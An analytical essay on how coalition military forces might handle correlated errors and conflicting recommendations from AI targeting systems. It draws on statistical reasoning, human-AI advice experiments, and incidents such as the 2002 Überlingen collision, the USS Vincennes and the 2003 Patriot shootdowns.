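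If the two systems in the valley had a correlation of 0.39, the chance that both flag the same harmless object would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 4.5%. Requiring both systems to agree would produce about 42 correct nominations and 43 false ones. The second system would still remove more than half of the 95 false nominations. But an officer who assumed the systems were independent would expect fewer than 10 false nominations, and would think an agreed nomination was 81% likely to be correct when the actual likelihood was about 50%.

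The correlation between models varies with the task. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) tested five models on a software classification problem and found that they provided the equivalent of about 1.6 independent evaluations. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 among the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. That figure probably overstates their shared bias, because some outcomes are unpredictable. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have identical errors without sharing a misconception.

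Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, examined what makes errors more independent. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Errors also coincided more on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones, which is a problem for a force that wants a second opinion mainly on unusual cases.

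*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, for a simple mathematical model, that adding more systems cannot eliminate an error they all share. Suppose each system is right 90% of the time, and half of the variation that determines its errors comes from a source common to all of them. A vote among an unlimited number of systems would still be wrong about 3.5% of the time.

Voting can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but 15 random guesses on a four-option question would include a correct one about 99% of the time. So a dissenting answer is weak evidence that the dissenter is right, though it is still a reason to look further.

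None of these tests used military imagery, but *HiBug2* (2025) did examine image software. It compared the groups of pictures on which different models performed worst. For four models that locate objects, the worst tenth overlapped by 86% on average, so a picture that one model handled poorly would often have caused problems for the others. For three models that identify species of bear, the overlap was only 31%. Allies cannot assume that either figure applies to their launcher detectors and would have to measure the overlap themselves.

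### Allies that share a platform, a model or data

Neighbouring companies or allied headquarters that share an AI model also share its flaws. Small Wars Journal contrasts this with a 2003 incident in which a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed its two crew. The fault in that case was in one battery's identification system, whereas a fault in a shared model would recur at every node that runs it.

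Independent systems give headquarters a chance to catch one another's errors, although sharing a model does not by itself increase the average number of errors. If ten headquarters each have a 10% chance of mistaking a similar convoy of farm trucks for launchers, the average is one error either way. When the systems are independent, typically one headquarters is wrong and the other nine could warn it, but identical systems would all make the same mistake, so asking a neighbour adds nothing. A shared model does have the advantage that one update can correct a known fault everywhere.

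Allies that share NATO's Maven can still use different models, but those models may depend on the same data. A case without AI shows the danger of relying on several sources that contain the same error. During the 1999 Kosovo campaign, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency several hundred yards away, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, several intelligence and military databases all listed the embassy at its pre-1996 location, although American officials had visited the new building. Staff would have caught the mistake if the databases had contained the correct location.

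American missile-warning rules require two independent sources, mainly infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States retaliates, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. The military calls this dual phenomenology. The two kinds of sensor tend to fail for different reasons. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as a missile attack, and in 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. In each case, the other kind of sensor would have been unlikely to give the same false alarm.

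The sources must also stay separate until someone compares them. In 1979 a training simulation got into the live computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of missile attacks, and screens there showed a massive Soviet strike. Officers discovered the mistake by checking the satellite and radar data directly. For the netted vehicles, a drone image and a report from someone in the valley would be a better pair than two models that analyse the same image.

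Allies can measure whether two systems' errors are independent before relying on that independence. Suppose they test both systems on 1,000 known trucks, and each wrongly flags 100 of them. If the errors are independent, the two systems should wrongly flag about 10 of the same trucks. If they share 45, the correlation between their errors is about 0.39. Each system's accuracy alone would not show this, so the allies would have to compare which vehicles each system gets wrong, including concealed and unusual ones.

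### Time, deception and legal disagreement

A second opinion takes time. If their errors are independent, the two systems in the valley disagree about 180 objects. If an officer spends ten minutes on each, the review takes 30 hours and finds nine real targets. Talbert accepts that some of his safeguards would have to give way in missile defence or against drone swarms, where a force may have only seconds, but he wants to keep them for deliberate and strategic strikes. He also proposes that, where resources allow, one person should find a target and another authorise the strike, though he acknowledges that this takes more staff and can cause delays. The second person will add little if the same highlighted building is all they see.

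An enemy can also deceive both systems. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real weapons, and the deceived side lost about half its forces. A decoy launcher with a realistic shape, a metal surface and a heater might fool a camera, a radar and an infrared sensor at once.

Requiring both systems to agree also lets the enemy protect a real launcher by hiding it from either one. If each system detects 90% of launchers and netting cuts one system's rate to 30%, the rate for the pair falls from 81% to 27%. Acting on a detection by either system would reduce this weakness, but a decoy would then need to fool only one of them.

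Some disagreements contain no information about the vehicles. If Ally B's system recommends holding fire only because its threshold is higher than Ally A's, that is not evidence that the vehicles are trucks. A rule that requires both systems to agree should therefore apply to their identifications. If the coalition applied it to their recommendations, it would in effect adopt the stricter ally's threshold, even when the systems agree about what is under the netting.

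## How people act when recommendations conflict

An officer who receives conflicting identifications of the vehicles under netting has to decide what to do about the conflict. A captain with delegated authority has to compare a recommendation with the view from the hillside. Lynch's commander has to consult the documentation behind each report, and a second system helps only if its disagreement with the first makes someone look again. Experiments and accident inquiries give some idea of how often people do these things.

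Automation bias is trusting a machine too readily, which can lead people to act on wrong advice or to do nothing because the system gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it outperforms human judgment. Neither term quite describes the position of an officer whose two systems disagree, because accepting one system's output means rejecting the other's.

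### Experiments with one adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing. About half the advice was wrong, and participants could change their answers after seeing it.

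People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate of change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI, a little knowledge makes people overconfident in it, and people who learn more come to understand its limits.

But this measure counts good and bad changes of answer alike. The participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to anyone who seemed to know more.

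Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% and 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between them. Paying attention to test records is a good habit for a commander whose two systems give conflicting recommendations.

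Military training may not explain the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the public, knew more about AI and had higher practice scores (77% compared with 52%). Kahn and colleagues adjusted for AI background and practice scores, but acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. The true rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower, because the comparison seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The comparison uses 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (about 44% of the 1,180 completed, or roughly 520).

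Studies of people with one adviser only partly show how people act with two. An officer with one adviser chooses between the advice and a first impression. If one system reports launchers and another reports trucks, one of the reports probably matches the officer's first impression, so the officer can keep that impression and believe that software has confirmed it. A general tendency to trust software also does not predict which system the officer will follow, which might depend on which report arrived first or which country built the system.

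### Experiments with several advisers

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had 428 online workers in the United States judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Three of the four groups also saw another worker's opinion, which agreed with the AI about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

The second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. In a second experiment, with 516 workers, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. Telling them this made no clear difference. Accuracy fell in two of the four groups that received second opinions.

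People seem to have treated disagreement as a reason to doubt the AI without considering how good the second opinion was. In the group with the least agreement, the second opinion differed from the AI on about 14 of the 20 reviews. Each review had two possible answers and the AI was wrong on only five reviews, so the second opinion must have been wrong on at least nine of those 14. A commander who discounted Ally A's report because a much weaker system disagreed would make the same mistake.

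In a third experiment with 336 workers, some could request a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, but only if the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. This modestly supports letting officers call for a second system instead of always showing them both.

The conditions were far from those in a command post. The "second AI" was a set of human judgments presented under that label. Each review had nearly 300 words, yet the typical worker finished the first experiment in under three minutes, which is too fast to read all 20 reviews. The results may mostly reflect people who barely examined the evidence, although an officer with 20 seconds per target, as some reports from Gaza describe, might examine it about as little.

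Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 crowd workers in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time. Each worker made 50 predictions of one kind: a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again. Workers answered before and after seeing the advice. Their final answers were more accurate with three AIs than with one on income (73.7% correct, compared with 70.6%) and on dating, but not on reoffending. Five AIs did not improve accuracy further.

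A single dissenting AI made people more likely to keep their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the income task, people kept a correct first answer only 21% of the time when all three AIs wrongly contradicted it, but 60% of the time when one of the three agreed with them. When their first answer was wrong, they adopted a correct majority view 46% of the time, compared with 90% when the AIs were unanimous.

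This supports Talbert's proposal to show competing hypotheses, but it also points to a drawback. Disagreement between the AIs may not explain the whole difference, because they probably disagree more often on hard cases.

When five AIs split four to one, accuracy still improved on all three tasks. When they split three to two, accuracy improved on none of the tasks, and people's confidence fell on two of them. The three-to-two split is the closest of these conditions to Lynch's scenario, which has no majority.

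*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a more relevant experiment, in which people would make forecasts with advice from a company's AI and a personal AI. In most cases, the average of the two recommendations would be exactly right. The experiment can show whether people combine the recommendations, as Lynch's commander could if they were well documented, or pick one.

### Doctors and diagnostic software

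When doctors disagree with diagnostic software, two informed judgments conflict. *Do as AI say* reports that physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the gullet, doctors more often made the opposite error, disregarding a correct AI suggestion and reaching a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Correct advice turned a wrong first diagnosis into a right one in only 8%.

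Experience does not reliably protect against either error, so an army cannot assume that veterans will handle conflicting recommendations well. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviews 11 studies of how expertise affects whether clinicians follow AI. Four found that experts followed it less often, and seven found no clear relationship.

People's behaviour also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) used hospital records to follow radiologists after their hospitals installed AI software to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists disagreed with nearly 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year this had fallen to about 13%. They may have learned when the software was right, or they may have started checking less carefully. A high approval rate for targets is ambiguous in the same way.

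Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, relays an argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay more attention to a system that often fails. Suppose an officer reviews 48 recommendations per shift from a system that is right 99.9% of the time. The officer will encounter an error about once every 21 shifts, and may by then be out of practice at spotting one. Similarly, if two systems almost always agree, the officer could stop expecting them to disagree and be less prepared when they do.

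### Überlingen, 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision is imminent. In its 2004 report, Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reconstructed what happened.

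A controller in Zurich, working alone at two stations with part of his equipment down for maintenance, noticed the danger late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a command to climb to the Tupolev's crew and a command to descend to the Boeing's crew. A pilot in the Tupolev pointed out the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew continued down. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS command and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

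Either plan would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level, and the TCAS plan was for the Tupolev to climb while the Boeing descended. The aircraft collided because each crew followed a different plan without knowing what the other was doing.

The investigators found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided 17 months earlier after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS.

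In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the instruction. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

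Allies can copy the practice of deciding before an emergency which recommendation takes precedence. If Ally A's artillery follows a recommendation to strike the netted vehicles while Ally B's patrol follows one to inspect them at close range, the strike could kill the patrol, even though each action might be reasonable on its own. A default rule could prevent this, provided both units know it and each is told what the other is doing.

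Choosing between two national targeting systems is harder than choosing between TCAS and a controller. The two TCAS units coordinate their instructions so that the aircraft move in opposite directions, which gives them a clear advantage over a controller who may be working from slower data. The targeting systems do not coordinate in this way, and neither is an obvious choice to overrule the other. Following an unnecessary TCAS warning usually leads to a brief climb or descent, while following a wrong strike recommendation could kill the farmers.

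### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft and could guide missiles against them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation.

The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, which shared data with the cruiser over a radio link, had given it 4131. The linked computers matched both tracks to the same aircraft and kept 4131. The number 4474 later went to an American attack aircraft far away. Anyone who still used 4474 to ask about the approaching aircraft could have received data on the attack aircraft instead.

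Crew members told their captain that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as an attacker might, but the Aegis recordings showed it climbing steadily. Later analysts argued that the crew had read data for a different plane, an attack aircraft that was descending. That would explain the false reports, but Fogarty put more weight on stress and on what he called "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. An operator had also reported a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably picked it up from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still set to search around the airport the airliner had left.

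Commander David Carlson, aboard the Sides, judged that the aircraft was not a threat without needing to identify it as an airliner. It was not heading close to his ship, his crew detected no radar emissions from it, and he knew of little an F-14 could do against a ship. The captain of the Vincennes apparently never heard this assessment before he fired. Carlson later recalled wondering whether the cruiser, with its better equipment, knew something he did not.

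Carlson's judgment was better than the other ship's, but he doubted it because that ship had more advanced technology. Any plan that relies on independent systems could fail in the same way, since an ally with an older targeting system might defer to one with newer software. The junior party needs a clear way to object, and the senior one has to hear the objection before it acts. The confusion over track numbers could also recur, with two allied headquarters arguing over "target 12" while looking at different vehicles.

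According to the investigation of the Vincennes, Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude and speed correctly but left the crew to identify it. The crew misread or misreported these readings rather than rejecting a recommendation to hold fire. These findings support only part of the account by Kahn and colleagues, who cite the case as algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

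Current software could flag that a report of a descent contradicts the recorded altitude, but it could not have removed the time pressure. Fogarty found that the captain, who was in the middle of a gun battle, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. A commander watching parked vehicles may have more time.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired at and damaged a Patriot radar that the pilot took for a threat.

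The British Ministry of Defence's Tornado inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they had to cover many types from around the world. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the codes it needed to recognise friendly aircraft.

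The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing.

The battery also had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. Other units had a fuller picture of the airspace, which might have contradicted the classification, but the crew could not see it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that poor links between air defence systems were a wider problem. It warned that people wrongly assumed these systems routinely shared and compared their tracks.

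The board also objected to how much the Patriot did automatically when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones, making roughly three in ten alarms false.

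The second shootdown came after the army had tried to limit automatic firing. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready" in response to what looked like a ballistic missile. The battery's system was still set to fire automatically, so readying the launchers allowed them to fire even though nobody had given a separate order to shoot. Commanders who change what an AI system may do have to check which permissions remain active.

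Each crew had one false classification and no effective challenge to it, so these cases show a lack of disagreement more than a conflict. The lesson about broken links applies directly to AI systems, because an independent system cannot help an officer who never receives its output. The lesson about classification applies less directly. Engineers could inspect and narrow the Patriot's criteria, but it is harder to find and correct the reason a trained image model mistakes a truck for a launcher. Such mistakes can also damage an alliance. Small Wars Journal reports that the coalition took months to resolve the friction over the Tornado.

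### Whether more inputs paralyse commanders

An officer on a modern network may have too much information, rather than too little like the Patriot crews. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Sergeant First Class Jerae Perez imagines a platoon leader whose drone video shows an empty tree line while headquarters' digital map marks a likely enemy position there. The confidence level is high for every source, and the platoon leader hesitates. Perez calls this "cognitive fratricide", meaning that a flood of information turns decisive leaders into "paralyzed validators".

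He says leaders hesitate because each new input takes time to reconcile with the others, and because they may worry about how a decision will look when they know senior officers are watching the same video. The second reason would apply even if every input agreed.

The argument is plausible, but Perez supports it with imagined scenes and general reasoning rather than measurements. The experiments support it only weakly. In the first experiment by Lu and colleagues, people took slightly longer when a second opinion often contradicted the AI, and Tsuchiya and Baba found that close splits reduced confidence. Neither effect amounts to paralysis, and because participants had to answer every case, the experiments could not have shown whether anyone would refuse to decide.

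The three sets of incidents do not fit the argument well either. The crew of the Vincennes had much confusing information and fired within minutes. The Tupolev's crew received opposite instructions and continued to descend. In both cases people committed too soon to one version of events. But this evidence overrepresents hasty action, because a shootdown or collision leads to an inquiry, while a platoon leader who waits until the launchers have driven away may leave no record.

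Perez wants exercises in which instructors switch off feeds, introduce conflicting data and reward quick decisions. He writes that "a delayed perfect decision is a failure in combat." That is sensible advice for a platoon under fire but poor advice for an officer looking at parked vehicles that may be farm trucks. An exercise that graded only speed would have rated the captain of the USS Vincennes well, even though his ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter.

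His proposal could nevertheless provide the missing data. Instructors could give some officers one feed and others two that conflict, and let all of them strike, wait or ask for another drone pass. The vehicles would be launchers that leave after ten minutes in half the runs and trucks in the other half. If conflicting feeds mainly caused paralysis, the officers who received them would let more launchers escape but strike at least as many trucks.
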